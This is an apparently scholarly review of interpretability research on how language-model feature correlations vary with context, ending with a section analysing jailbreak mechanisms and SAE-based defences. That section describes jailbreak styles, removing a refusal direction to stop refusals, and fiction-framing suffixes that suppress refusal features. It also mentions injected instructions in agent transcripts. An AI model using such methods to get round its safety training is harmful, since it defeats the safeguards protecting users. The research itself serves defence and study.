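The columns of $D$ are feature directions, as in an SAE's decoder. An attention layer compares the current activation with earlier ones and builds the predictable code $z_{p,t}$ from a weighted average of information about earlier tokens. TFA subtracts the predictable part from the activation, and an ordinary sparse encoder turns the remainder into the novel code $z_{n,t}$. The sparsity constraint applies only to the novel code, so TFA assumes that new information is independent over time, but not that the activity as a whole is.

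Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2026) call their method "Temporal SAE" in the conference version of *Priors in Time*. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) presents a different method with a similar name, which reserves some features in advance for slowly changing information and trains them to have similar activations on neighbouring tokens.

After training on a billion activations from Gemma-2-2B, TFA explained 79% of the variance on web text, the same as the best standard SAE. The predictable part supplied about 80% of the reconstruction's length, but on its own it explained 17% of the variance, compared with 66% for the novel part. Most of the difference between one token's activity and another's is therefore in the novel part. These proportions may depend on the layer, since the predictable part supplied about 40% of the length in a late layer of Llama-3.1-8B.

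Lubana and colleagues tested TFA on 50 short stories, written by GPT-5, with sudden changes of event. Predictable codes were much more similar for two tokens from the same event than for two from different events. Standard SAE codes generally had low similarity, and grouping them by similarity mostly put repeated words together, such as every "and". In another test, they split the model's activity on children's stories into slowly and quickly changing parts. On a scale where 1 means identical structure, the predictable code scored 0.75 for similarity to the slow part, while standard SAEs scored 0.35 to 0.37.

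Some of this smoothness comes from TFA's design. Neighbouring tokens share almost all their earlier text, so averages over that text tend to be similar. But averaging alone would not make the codes change at the boundaries between events, so those changes are stronger evidence that TFA detects structure in the story.

Garden-path sentences mislead the reader at first. In "The old man the boat", "man" looks like a noun until "the boat" shows that it is a verb. Lubana and colleagues compared 50 such sentences with unambiguous versions, such as "The sailors man the boat". They reasoned that a model must keep both readings open until the object appears, so the similarity between subject and verb should be about the same in both versions. The similarities in the two versions were 0.47 and 0.44 for the predictable code, and 0.09 and 0.38 for a Top-K SAE.

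The test shows that the predictable code is less sensitive to the misleading wording. They describe this as parsing the sentences correctly, which overstates the result. The model processes "man" before it reaches "the boat", so its activity on "man" cannot reflect a later correction.

For dialogue, they used the first 350 tokens of each of 1,000 conversations with a chat version of Gemma-2-2B. When they plotted the codes in two dimensions, only the predictable code cleanly separated the user's tokens from the assistant's and arranged them from early to late. Such plots can distort distances, and this one doesn't show whether the direction for a given concept changes during a conversation.

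The closest test of a change in how concepts are related used relations that existed only within the text. The researchers assigned random words to the nine points of a 3 × 3 grid and gave the model a long list of words produced by moving at random between neighbouring points. The predictable codes were clearly arranged like the grid, while the standard SAE codes were only partly so. For four of the nine words, swapping in the predictable code of another word changed the model's next-word predictions to fit the new position. None of the standard SAEs produced this effect. The model had therefore learned new relations between words during the text, but the experiment measured the geometry of the codes, not which features fired together.

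### A timescale for each feature

TFA puts all slow information into one dense code, whereas Luo and colleagues studied how long individual features last. Using standard SAEs for Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, they measured how much of the rise in activity along a feature's direction remained at later tokens after the feature fired. Some of the rise remained after 512 tokens in ordinary documents, but it faded to about zero much sooner in a control made of sentences from different documents. The persistence therefore depends on the whole document as well as the sentence.

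Ignoring this persistence does little harm to reconstruction. Adding a contribution from the previous token's features to a BatchTopK SAE removed only 0.89% of the remaining error in Pythia-160M and about 0.40% in Gemma-2-2B.

A Persistent SAE gives each feature $j$ a running state. With $a_j(t)$ as the feature's sparse activation on the current token, the state is

$$h_j(t)=a_j(t)+\lambda_j\,\big[h_j(t-1)-a_j(t)\big]$$

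The state of feature $j$ is a weighted average of its previous value, with weight $\lambda_j$, and the feature's current activation. The decoder reconstructs the activity from the states $h$, and training sets each $\lambda_j$ between 0 and 0.999. With $\lambda_j=0.13$, about the median in Pythia-160M, 13% of the state carries over to the next token. A feature for cosmology in Gemma-2-2B had a $\lambda_j$ of 0.918, so its state halves about every eight tokens unless the feature fires again.

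Luo and colleagues call the 1% of features with the highest $\lambda_j$ "slow". These tend to follow a broad topic, while fast features respond to particular words or strings. To test this, Luo and colleagues joined exam questions from different subjects and trained a simple classifier to identify the current subject. For Gemma-2-2B, the classifier scored 0.80 with the slow features and 0.52 with a random 1% of a BatchTopK SAE's features, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

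With all the features, the scores were much closer, at 0.83 for the Persistent SAE and 0.79 for the BatchTopK SAE. Averaging the BatchTopK features over time, with $\lambda=0.9$ for every feature, raised the score to 0.91, although the averaged features explained at most 33% of the variance. Learning separate timescales therefore helps mainly by concentrating most of the information about the subject in a few features while keeping reconstruction good.

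Luo and colleagues also studied which features fire near each other. For each feature, they found the eight partners whose rate of firing within 16 tokens of it was furthest above chance. Their example groups correspond to topics such as sport, clinical studies and family. They then placed a new document after a passage, on either the same subject or a different one. A feature's partners were more active when the subject stayed the same, and the difference lasted for up to 256 tokens. Randomly chosen features, matched to the partners in firing rate and timescale, showed no such difference.

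This is the most direct evidence here about groups of features, but it measures only how active the groups are. A whole group becomes more or less active as the subject changes, which by itself creates correlations in a text that covers several subjects. It remains unclear whether the links between features within a group also change.

In a monitoring test, Gemma-2-2B read transcripts of another model working as an AI agent, some of which contained malicious instructions hidden in outside text. A classifier trained on the last token of that text worked best with fast features or a standard SAE, but slow features retained more of the signal up to 350 tokens later. A state that halves every eight tokens could not last that long by itself, so later activations must renew it for features like the cosmology one. Luo and colleagues also think renewed activation contributes.

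### Costs compared with standard SAEs

Luo and colleagues trained all three designs on the same number of tokens from Gemma-2-2B. The label score below measures how well a written description of a feature predicts when the feature fires.

| | BatchTopK SAE | TFA | Persistent SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 73% | 62% | 73% |
| Non-zero values the decoder reads per token | 20 | 3,678 | 560 |
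| Label score | 0.87 | 0.78 (novel code) | 0.85 (fast 0.89, slow 0.79) |
| Trainable parameters | 75.5 million | 1,112 million | 75.5 million |

TFA does worse here than in Lubana and colleagues' tests, where it matched standard SAEs. They trained it on about twice as many tokens, so TFA may need more training. They also report that the novel part sometimes dominated during training, often in Llama models, and made the predictable part useless until they switched from Top-K to BatchTopK. TFA could help researchers measure correlations by letting them compare novel codes after removing much of a shared topic's influence. Its predictable code is harder to use because thousands of its entries are active at once.

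The Persistent SAE reconstructs as well as a standard SAE, but this is partly because its decoder uses more values. When the decoder was limited to the 20 largest values per token, the Persistent SAE explained 69% of the variance, compared with 72% for the BatchTopK SAE. Its slow features are also harder to describe, and their smoothness comes from the averaging. Before averaging, their activations fluctuate more than those of a standard SAE.

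Averaging causes two problems when correlating the states $h$. First, if one feature fires on a token and another fires on the next, both states are non-zero on the second token, so correlating them is like counting co-activation over a window. Second, averaging leaves less independent data. With $\lambda=0.9$ for two features, 1,000 tokens of their states carry about as much information about their correlation as 105 independent tokens, even if the original activations were independent from one token to the next. Correlating the activations $a$ avoids both problems.

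## What stays fixed and what changes between kinds of text

Researchers can find out what changes between texts by building a separate map for each text and comparing the maps. In *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models*, Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026) did this for thousands of web texts, mapping neurons rather than SAE features. They define a neuron as one entry of the residual stream at a given layer, so GPT-2 Small has 768 per layer.

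### A correlation matrix for each text

The texts came from OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages, and had between 256 and 1,024 tokens each. For every pair of neurons, Zheng and colleagues computed the Pearson correlation over the tokens of one text, which gave a 768 × 768 matrix per text for GPT-2. They then trained a probe, a small model that takes this matrix as its input, to predict the text's perplexity. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. If the model gives the actual token at position $i$ a probability of $p_i$, the perplexity of a text with $T$ tokens is

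$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\ln p_i\Big)$$

A model that gave every token a probability of 1/20 would have a perplexity of 20.

They used about 10,000 texts per model, 80% for training and the rest for testing. For comparison, they trained other probes on the neurons' activations. They also predicted the year of an artwork or the coordinates of a place from texts about it. The table gives $R^2$ for the better of two probes, one linear and one with a hidden layer. $R^2$ is the share of the variation between test texts that the probe explained.

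| Model | Input to the probe | Perplexity | Year of artwork | Location of place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | activations | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.57 |
| GPT-2 | correlations | 0.91 | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| Pythia-160M | activations | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.58 |
| Pythia-160M | correlations | 0.89 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | activations | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | correlations | 0.91 | 0.55 | 0.71 |

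Removing the weakest 90% of links hardly worsened predictions of perplexity. With only the strongest 1% left, $R^2$ was still above 0.6. Matrices from the middle layers gave the best predictions.

The correlations between neurons must differ reliably from text to text, because a probe could predict nothing from a matrix that was the same for every text. Pearson correlation ignores each neuron's mean and spread, so the probe could not directly use changes in a neuron's average activation. But some of the difference could come from the mix of tokens in each text, which affects pooled correlations.

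### Other explanations for the prediction

The large gap between the two kinds of probe depends partly on how the researchers summarised the activations, because a neuron has a different activation on every token. For artworks and places, they averaged over the text, and in a later test they used only the last token. They do not say which they used for perplexity. An average hides all variation within the text, and the activations on a single token may contain little information about how well the model predicted hundreds of others. The matrix also contains 294,528 different correlations, compared with 768 activations. A fairer baseline would at least include each neuron's standard deviation over the text.

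Zheng and colleagues did not test whether text length could explain the result. Longer texts tend to have lower perplexity because models usually predict tokens better when more text precedes them. Length can also affect the matrix. Language models often have a few neurons that take extreme values on the first token. Suppose two such neurons both reach 100 on the first token and otherwise vary independently around zero with a standard deviation of 1. Their correlation is 0.98 over 256 tokens but 0.91 over 1,024, because the extreme token has less influence in a longer text. Even a linear probe could use this difference to estimate length.

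Repetition could also affect both perplexity and correlations. If a page repeats the same 20-token line 25 times, the model soon predicts the line almost perfectly. If the model's activity also repeats, the 500 tokens provide only about 20 distinct measurements. Correlations between unrelated neurons would then typically be about 0.23 in size, compared with 0.04 for 500 independent tokens. A probe with a hidden layer could learn that larger correlations go with lower perplexity, but a linear probe could not, because positive and negative errors tend to cancel out. The linear probe for GPT-2 still reached an $R^2$ of 0.85, so random error is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

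Researchers could first predict perplexity from length and the share of repeated tokens, then check how much adding the correlation matrix improves the prediction.

### Hubs that appear in every text

Some of the structure hardly changes. Zheng and colleagues averaged the matrices for two Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and picked the 50 neurons most strongly linked to the others (those with the highest degree). Nearly 40 of these were hubs in every text.

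According to the paper's main text, these counts come from OpenWebText, but according to the figure caption, they come from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. Exam questions share a format, so finding the same hubs in all of them would be less surprising than finding them across web pages. Either way, the counts come from a single collection, so they only weakly support the conclusion that these neurons are hubs "regardless of the input". A neuron can also remain a hub while its partners change. For example, a neuron with strong links to 100 neurons in code and a different 100 in novels could have the same rank in both.

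The hubs may be the neurons with extreme activations. Two neurons like those in the earlier example would correlate at more than 0.9 in every text. Zheng and colleagues did not test this directly, but they found that the hubs and the neurons with the highest activation had different effects on the model, so the two groups cannot be identical. However, a neuron that reaches 100 on one token out of 500 and stays near zero otherwise averages only 0.2, so a ranking by average activation could miss it. Recomputing the matrices without the first token would be a simple check.

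The comparison came from an experiment that set 1% of the neurons in a middle layer to zero while the model answered MMLU questions. Zeroing random neurons lowered accuracy by less than 1%, and zeroing the most active ones lowered it by at least 20%. Zeroing the hubs lowered it by 45.4% in the smallest of five Qwen2.5 models and by 69.8% in the largest, which has 14 billion parameters.

These figures appear to be relative to each model's original score. If so, the 1.5-billion-parameter model fell from about 58% correct to about 25%, the score expected from guessing among four options. The larger drops in larger models may then only mean that those models started with higher scores. The experiment is good evidence that the hubs matter, but it does not show that the model depends on their correlations, because setting a neuron to zero removes its activity as well.

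### True and false answers

TruthfulQA is a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. Zheng and colleagues joined each question to each of its true and false answers, making 5,918 texts, and trained a probe to tell true from false using the correlation matrix. The probe was up to 9.73% more accurate than methods based on activations.

They also compared the matrices for each question using an index:

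$$C=C_{TT}+C_{HH}-2C_{TH}$$

Here $C_{TT}$ is the average correlation between the matrices of two true answers, $C_{HH}$ between those of two false answers, and $C_{TH}$ between those of a true and a false answer. The index is positive when two answers of the same kind have more similar matrices than a true and a false answer do. It was positive for over 80% of the questions.

As printed, the formula for these averages includes each matrix's correlation with itself, which is always 1. With these self-comparisons included, $C$ would equal the squared distance between the averages of the standardised true and false matrices, and could never be negative. Since some questions did not have a positive index, the researchers probably left the self-comparisons out. Without them, the index would be positive about half the time if the true and false matrices did not really differ, so 80% is well above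 chance.

However, the difference may come from wording rather than truth. False answers to the same question often repeat one misconception in slightly different words, while true answers often deny it. Similar wording could make the matrices similar, and the researchers did not control for it. They also don't say whether they kept all the answers to a question together when they divided the data into training and test sets. If they didn't, the probe could have classified some false answers correctly because it was trained on rewordings of them.

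Zheng and colleagues call the false answers hallucinations, but the model only read answers that people had written. The result is therefore weak evidence about what happens when a model makes a false statement of its own.

### Links between SAE features in two collections

*Conditional Dependence Structure in Sparse Autoencoder Features*, an ICML 2026 workshop paper, provides the closest measurement of how the structure of SAE features differs between collections of text. It reports graphs of features from Google's Gemma Scope SAEs on FineWeb, a collection of general web text, and WMDP-bio, which covers hazardous biology. Links in the graphs represent conditional dependence rather than ordinary correlation.

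The method first screens for likely partners of each feature, because testing every combination would take too long. It then uses lasso, a form of regression that sets most coefficients to zero. For feature $j$, with activation $f_j(t)$ on token $t$, lasso minimises

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(f_j(t)-\sum_{k\neq j}\beta_{jk}f_k(t)\Big)^2+\lambda\sum_{k\neq j}|\beta_{jk}|$$

The sums over $k$ include all the candidate partners. The first part rewards accurate prediction of feature $j$ from the others, and the second penalises large coefficients. A larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer links. If two features are correlated only because both depend on a third, lasso should drop the link between them.

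An earlier trial of this approach used Gemma 2 27B and an SAE with about 131,000 features. It screened pairs of features by their ordinary correlations and kept a link only if each feature helped predict the other. The procedure was run on 30 random samples of FineWeb, and again on copies of those samples in which each feature's activations were shuffled separately.

| Samples in which a link appeared | Links found | Links expected from shuffled data |
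|---|---|---|
| at least 1 | 204,609 | 196,273 |
| at least 2 | 57,047 | 1,981 |
| at least 3 | 31,429 | 110 |
| at least 10 | 5,286 | 0 |
| all 30 | 302 | 0 |

Nearly all links that appeared in only one sample could be due to chance, but most of those that appeared in two or more were probably real. The 302 most stable links joined 227 features. Several small groups of these features were grammatical, such as one for possessive pronouns and another for forms of "to be" in descriptive contexts. Many of the smallest groups consisted of near-duplicates of a single feature.

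The later paper reports sparse, modular graphs for both collections, which stayed stable when the researchers resampled the data. The collections shared only some of this organisation. Neither the features' directions nor their ordinary correlations explained the graphs well. By contrast, *The Geometry of Concepts* reports a good match between co-activation and direction, but it compared broad groups rather than individual links.

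The paper's abstract gives no figure for how much of the graph the two collections share. Such a figure would need a baseline, because the 30 samples of FineWeb often produced different links from one another. If the method has a 50% chance of detecting a real link in each of two collections, it will find the link in both 25% of the time and in only one 50% of the time. Two thirds of the links it found would then look specific to one collection, even though they all existed in both. Comparing two halves of FineWeb would provide this baseline.

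Lasso can also make identical structure look different between kinds of text. When two features are near-duplicates, it tends to keep one and drop the other, and small differences in the data can determine which. A third feature might therefore appear to be linked to one of them in web text and to the other in biology text. Merging near-duplicates before the comparison would reduce this problem.

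A level shift can also look like a missing link. For example, two features for viruses may fire so rarely in general web text that the method cannot detect their connection there. To rule this out, researchers could compare only features that fire often in both collections, using equal numbers of activations. They could also measure each link's strength in both. *Data Shared Neighbourhood Selection for multi-condition network inference* (2026) presents a statistical method, first applied to proteins in blood, that separates links found in only one condition from links that are present in both but differ in strength.

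The shared part of the SAE graphs may be mostly grammar, since several of the most stable groups in FineWeb are grammatical. Many of the general features that Winnicki and colleagues filtered out of their biology map tracked punctuation, formatting or expressions of quantity, but a study of what all texts have in common would have to keep such features.

### Groups of neurons across texts and models

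Several studies have applied methods from brain imaging to groups of neurons. In one of the first, *On Functional Activations in Deep Neural Networks*, Nencka, Muftuler and colleagues (2023) gave a small scientific language model prompts on five academic subjects, alternating with prompts on other topics. They recorded 259,744 values inside the model for every token it wrote. The sets of values that responded overlapped much more between two runs on the same subject than between runs on different subjects. The researchers tested each value separately, so these are level shifts rather than changes in correlation.

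Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Brain-like Functional Organization within Large Language Models*, studied which neurons vary together by running the transcript of one spoken story through BERT, an older language model, and three generations of Llama. 64 patterns over time explained about 60% of the variation in neuron activity in BERT and 50% in the Llama models. They then linked these patterns to brain scans of 59 people who had listened to the story. However, they averaged the activity over several tokens and smoothed it to match the slow blood signal in the scans, which can make neurons look more alike. Because they used only one story, they could not compare different texts.

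*Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) covers news, Wikipedia, mathematics and code. The researchers used independent component analysis, which describes activity as a mixture of patterns that are as statistically independent as possible. The neurons with the largest weights in a pattern form a network. The researchers combined 100 texts to find ten template networks, then looked for similar networks in 100 other texts of each kind, one text at a time.

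In Qwen2.5-3B, the seventh template had between 55 and 73 matches in every kind of text. The eighth had 64 in code and none elsewhere, while the tenth had 55 to 70 in the other three kinds and only two in code. The paper does not make clear whether all four kinds of text shared the same templates. If they did, these counts would be good evidence for a mixture of common and specialised networks. If each kind had its own set, the eighth template for code and the eighth for news would be unrelated.

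The matching rule was also loose. Two 60-neuron networks counted as similar if they shared at least 21 neurons. Random sets would rarely overlap that much, but networks could if a few highly variable neurons belonged to most of them. GPT-2 had many matches in nearly every category, whereas ChatGLM3, a six-billion-parameter model, had only 19 in total. Liu and colleagues suggest that larger models divide their functions more finely, so ten networks per text may be too few to find them.

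*FNF* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by part of the same group, tested whether different models have the same networks. It extracted 64 networks from each of two models using ten Wikipedia texts. For every pair of networks, one from each model, it correlated the rise and fall in their average activity over each text, then averaged the correlations across texts. The score, called a functional network fingerprint, is the average for the best-matching pair.

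The score was 0.95 between Llama 2 7B and its chat version. It was only 0.21 and 0.30 between the chat version and two models with the same architecture that other developers had trained from scratch. The organisation therefore depends heavily on training, not just on architecture. But each score is the highest of 4,096 correlations and doesn't measure the other pairs. It also compares two models on the same texts, so it cannot measure whether a network changes between kinds of text.

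Zheng and colleagues provide better evidence that the text shapes correlations. They trained a system to match the correlation matrices of two models that had processed the same text. For GPT-2 and Pythia, the system scored 92 out of 100, where 50 is chance. This means, roughly, that it ranked the matrix for the same text above the matrix for another text 92% of the time. The two models were trained separately and share no weights, so the common signal must come from the text. That signal could still reflect simple properties of the text, such as length.

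### Reasoning, repetition and noisy sampling

*Dynamical Systems Analysis Reveals Functional Regimes in Large Language Models* (Ugail and Howard, 2026) compares kinds of text that a model wrote itself. GPT-2-medium produced 256 tokens at a time in response to reasoning prompts or requests to repeat a word or phrase. In a third condition, it answered the reasoning prompts with very random word choices. Each of these conditions had 15 trials. Two more conditions used damaged versions of the model.

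They combined two measures of 128 randomly chosen neurons in four layers. The first, the Hurst exponent, describes how long fluctuations in a single neuron persist, so it contains no information about relationships between neurons. The second concerns how neurons vary together. After keeping only fluctuations that repeat every 7 to 20 tokens, the researchers estimated each neuron's phase $\theta_i(t)$, which is its position in the cycle, and calculated

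$$R(t)=\Big|\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}e^{\mathrm{i}\theta_i(t)}\Big|$$

$R(t)$ is 1 when all $N$ neurons are at the same point in the cycle and close to 0 when their phases are spread evenly. The paper's measure, metastability, is the standard deviation of $R(t)$ over the text.

The combined index averaged 0.41 for reasoning, −0.19 for very random choices and −0.58 for repetition. Of the reported comparisons with reasoning, only the one with very random choices remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Ugail and Howard report a $t$ value of 2.48 for reasoning against repetition, but the averages and standard errors in their table imply about 7.9.

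Metastability averaged between 0.039 and 0.041 in all five conditions. If 128 neurons had completely unrelated phases, the expected standard deviation would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-\pi/4}{128}}\approx 0.041$$

The measured values are about what unrelated neurons would produce. Correlations may still exist, because neurons that move in opposite directions can cancel out those that move together, but this measure gives little sign of them. The differences in the index may instead reflect how long individual fluctuations last, as well as small differences in metastability. Repetitive text has different rhythms from an explanation, whether or not the relationships between neurons change.

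### How much is common to all texts

Zheng and colleagues give the most direct estimate of how much stays the same. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, they averaged the correlation matrices for exam questions in each of ten subjects. The average matrices for any two subjects correlated at more than 0.9, similar to the figure for human brain networks at rest and during tasks. Mathematics, physics and engineering correlated at more than 0.98 with one another, but at less than 0.95 with law.

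The differences between subjects are probably not just sampling error, because the sciences and engineering resembled one another more than they resembled law. A linear probe also identified a question's subject from its matrix, with average accuracy 9.39% higher than from activations. But law questions often describe long scenarios, so length and style may explain some of the difference. Comparing two halves of the law questions would provide a baseline here too.

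These high correlations are between averages, so the matrices of individual texts could still differ greatly from one another. Suppose each text's matrix is the sum of a common part and an unrelated part specific to that text, and the two parts vary equally. The matrices of two individual texts would then correlate at 0.5, while two averages over 100 texts each would correlate at 0.99, because averaging cancels most of the text-specific parts.

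The common part may also carry information about a text's subject. *Decompose Sparsely Where You Should, Absorb Densely Where You Should Not* describes a compact part of the residual stream that standard SAEs represent inefficiently. Removing it reduced the accuracy of classifying exam questions by topic from 98.7% to chance, while removing 2,048 topic-related SAE features instead made almost no difference. If SAEs spread this information over so many features, a change of subject might alter many links slightly rather than a few strongly. A graph that kept only the strongest links could then look more stable than the model's activity is.

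The evidence suggests that different kinds of text share a substantial common structure, including persistent hubs and probably many grammatical links, with smaller differences between the averages for different subjects. The evidence is strongest for neurons in small models reading web pages and exam questions. For SAE features, there is evidence of both shared and specific links, but no reliable estimate of their proportions. Researchers could estimate these by taking many texts of equal length from several subjects and comparing how much correlations differ between texts on the same subject and between texts on different subjects.

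## Jailbreak prompts

Jailbreak prompts get around a model's safety training in several ways. Some keep the request intact and add text around it, such as a role for the model to play. Others reword the request to look harmless, or come from a program that revises the prompt until it works. The first kind is the most useful for studying context, because researchers can compare the same request with and without the added text.

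### The refusal direction

In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues reported that a single direction in a chat model's activity controls whether it refuses. They averaged the activity over harmful instructions and over harmless ones, then took the difference:

$$r=\bar{x}_{\text{harmful}}-\bar{x}_{\text{harmless}}, \qquad \hat{r}=\frac{r}{\lVert r\rVert}$$

Removing each activation's component along this direction, which turns $x$ into $x-(\hat{r}\cdot x)\,\hat{r}$, largely stopped models from refusing, and adding the direction made them refuse more. These results suggested a simple account of jailbreaks as a level shift, where the direction stays the same but activity along it falls.

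*Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2026) describes findings that complicate this account. In one study, models internally represented the request as harmful in 90% of successful jailbreaks but answered anyway. Another study found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal. The method for finding $r$ cannot distinguish the two, because the harmful instructions are also the ones the model refuses. If harmfulness and refusal are separate, a jailbreak could weaken the link between them.

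### Harm features and refusal features

In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) studied this link in chat versions of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each of seven categories of harmful request, they took SAE features close to the refusal direction and estimated which ones most affected whether the reply began with "I", as in "I cannot help". They called the features common to all seven categories refusal features (7 in Gemma, 10 in Llama) and the others harm features.

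Pushing the harm features to negative values lowered the refusal features' activation by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama. Pushing random features the same way lowered it by only 5% and 19%. So in ordinary harmful requests, the refusal features depend partly on the harm features.

Next, they took harmful prompts disguised as harmless ones and had GPT-4o rewrite them without the disguise. They kept the pairs in which the model refused the undisguised version. The table shows how much lower activation was in the disguised version.

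| Model and outcome of the disguised prompt | Refusal features | Harm features |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, model complied | 73% | 49% |
| Gemma, model refused | 18% | 30% |
| Llama, model complied | 40% | 10% |
| Llama, model refused | 10% | 5% |

In Llama, successful jailbreaks lowered the activation of the refusal features four times as much as that of the harm features. This difference in activation levels could come from a weaker link between the two groups, or from some other influence that lowers the refusal features while leaving the link intact. The two versions of the prompt also differ in wording, so the surrounding context isn't the only thing that changed.

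Another experiment left the request unchanged and added a suffix that framed it as fiction or satire. In one example from Gemma, a single word in the suffix sharply lowered the refusal features. After that word, suppressing the harm features had much less additional effect. This result comes closest, of the jailbreak results discussed here, to showing a change in how two groups of features are related.

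However, the effect may be smaller only because there was less activation left to remove. Full suffixes lowered Gemma's refusal features by 72% on average, leaving 28%. If suppressing the harm features still halved the remaining activation, it would remove 14 percentage points instead of 50, even though the proportional link had not changed. To rule this out, Yeo and colleagues would need to report the effect as a share of the remaining activation.

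### The same request with and without a jailbreak

Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, kept the wording of the request fixed. Their method, CC-Delta, records SAE features on the tokens of a harmful request, first alone and then inside a jailbreak. For request $i$, with $T$ tokens, it computes

$$d^{(i)}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} z_t^{(i)}-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\tilde{z}_t^{(i)}$$

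where $z_t$ holds the feature activations on token $t$ of the request alone and $\tilde{z}_t$ holds those on the same token inside the jailbreak.

Comparing whole prompts would mostly measure the jailbreak's vocabulary. If a 15-token request sits inside 300 tokens of other text, that text makes up about 95% of the tokens being averaged. When the comparison uses only the request's tokens, which are the same with and without the jailbreak, any difference must come from the text before the request or from the request's new position.

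The data consisted of 404 requests, each in five jailbreak templates, making 2,020 pairs. Assogba and colleagues discarded features that changed in more than 95% of pairs, since these probably responded to the templates in general. They tested whether each remaining feature tended to rise or fall, correcting for the number of features, and ranked those that passed by the size and consistency of the change.

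In Llama-3.1-8B, all of the top 25 features were weaker inside the jailbreak, and 19 of them never fired there. This is a clear level shift, but its cause is less certain. The Llama SAE used a Top-K design, in which features can switch off because others have become stronger. Any long introduction might also silence some of these features, and the experiment didn't test this with harmless text of the same length, as the matched-prompt protocol would. The features' labels don't help much, since one is about health-conscious drinks and another is about musicians.

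CC-Delta defends against jailbreaks by adding the average lost activation back to the selected features while the model runs. Because the SAE's decoder is linear apart from a constant, this adds the same vector to the model's activity on every ordinary token. The defence therefore corrects activation levels without changing how any two directions in that layer correlate across those tokens, although correlations in later layers could still change as a result.

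The table gives safety scores, where 100 means the model gave no harmful help. A defence could lower scores for knowledge, instruction following and fluency by at most 10 points each. The comparison method, contrastive activation addition (CAA), adds the average difference between whole prompts without using an SAE. In the adaptive attack, a second model revises the prompt in response to the first model's answers.

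| Model | Twelve fixed attacks: none / CC-Delta / CAA | Adaptive attack: none / CC-Delta / CAA |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 54 / 63 / 60 | 22 / 30 / 24 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 56 / 71 / 70 | 19 / 25 / 22 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68 / 74 / 67 | 17 / 32 / 18 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53 / 70 / 57 | 17 / 36 / 21 |

CC-Delta does better than CAA but still leaves the models vulnerable. With a 25-point limit, its score against the adaptive attack rises to between 63 and 68 in three models, but only to 34 in Gemma-2-9B. On the fixed attacks against Llama, adding a reminder to behave responsibly scored 77, higher than CC-Delta, with almost no loss on the other tests.

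The pairing itself seems to help. When the researchers compared all the tokens in Llama's prompts instead of just the request tokens, the defence did more damage for the same gain in safety. The features they chose using five templates also worked against reworded requests, which suggests the features are not specific to those templates.

### Failed and successful attacks as attribution graphs

A feature can keep its usual activation but have a different effect on later features. An attribution graph tries to show such effects for a single prompt. Wagle, Uddin and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs*, give the link from feature $i$ to a later feature $j$ the weight

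$$w_{ij}=\frac{\partial u_j}{\partial a_i}\,a_i$$

Here $a_i$ is the activation of feature $i$, $u_j$ is the input that determines the activation of feature $j$, and the derivative is how much $u_j$ changes per unit change in $a_i$.

A correlation map, by contrast, needs many tokens or prompts, and its links don't show whether one feature influences the other, or in which direction. Suppose feature $i$ is always at 5 and the derivative of feature $j$ with respect to $i$ is 0.4. Feature $i$ then contributes 2 to feature $j$ in every prompt, so the attribution graph links them, but the correlation map doesn't because $i$ never varies.

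A level shift alone can change an attribution graph, so changed paths don't prove that the features interact differently. If $a_i$ halves while the derivative stays the same, $w_{ij}$ halves too. A path's weight is the product of its links' weights, so if this happened at each of four links, the path's weight would fall to a sixteenth.

Wagle and colleagues compared 30 pairs of prompts on Llama-2-7B-chat, each with a harmless request and an attack. Only four attacks succeeded. Their features came from transcoders, which resemble SAEs but imitate the output of an MLP block. The main graphs covered layers 0 to 5. They matched similar features between each pair's two graphs and correlated four measures of change with the attack's success.

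| Measure of change | Layers 0–5 | Layers 0–15 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of features without a match | 0.21 | −0.12 |
| Number of features that lost over half their activation | −0.13 | −0.18 |
| Number of new features | 0.16 | −0.11 |
| Average relative change in the 20 strongest paths | 0.46 | 0.21 |

Only the 0.46 was statistically significant. The effect was concentrated in attacks that moved from a harmless subject to a related harmful one. Among 11 of these, the four successful attacks had the four largest path changes. The probability of this happening by chance would be 1 in 330 if the 11 had been chosen in advance, but the researchers singled them out after seeing the results.

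They attribute the weaker result over 16 layers to poor transcoders in the middle of the model. But the transcoders for layers 3 and 5, both part of the main analysis, explained only 21% and 44% of the variance, according to their table. The path measures from the two analyses were also nearly uncorrelated across the 30 pairs (−0.06). In another 500 pairs, the harmless prompt and the attack were about unrelated subjects. The two graphs in each of these pairs shared no paths, so the path measure was always zero.

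One successful attack had a dense block of strongly active features in layer 10 that was almost absent from a harmless prompt and a failed attack. The successful attack also had wider activity in layer 4. The failed attack, which added a harmful instruction to a harmless baking request, lost about 20 features from layers 25 to 31 and gained 21 in layers 29 to 31.

Wagle and colleagues say that the failed attack resembled the harmless prompt because the model refused and its processing was largely preserved. A simpler explanation is that both prompts began with the same baking request. Later tokens cannot affect activity on earlier ones, so activity on the shared opening had to be the same. The two prompts differed much more on the other measurements, with the graph shrinking from 90 features to 33 and an overall similarity of only 11%.

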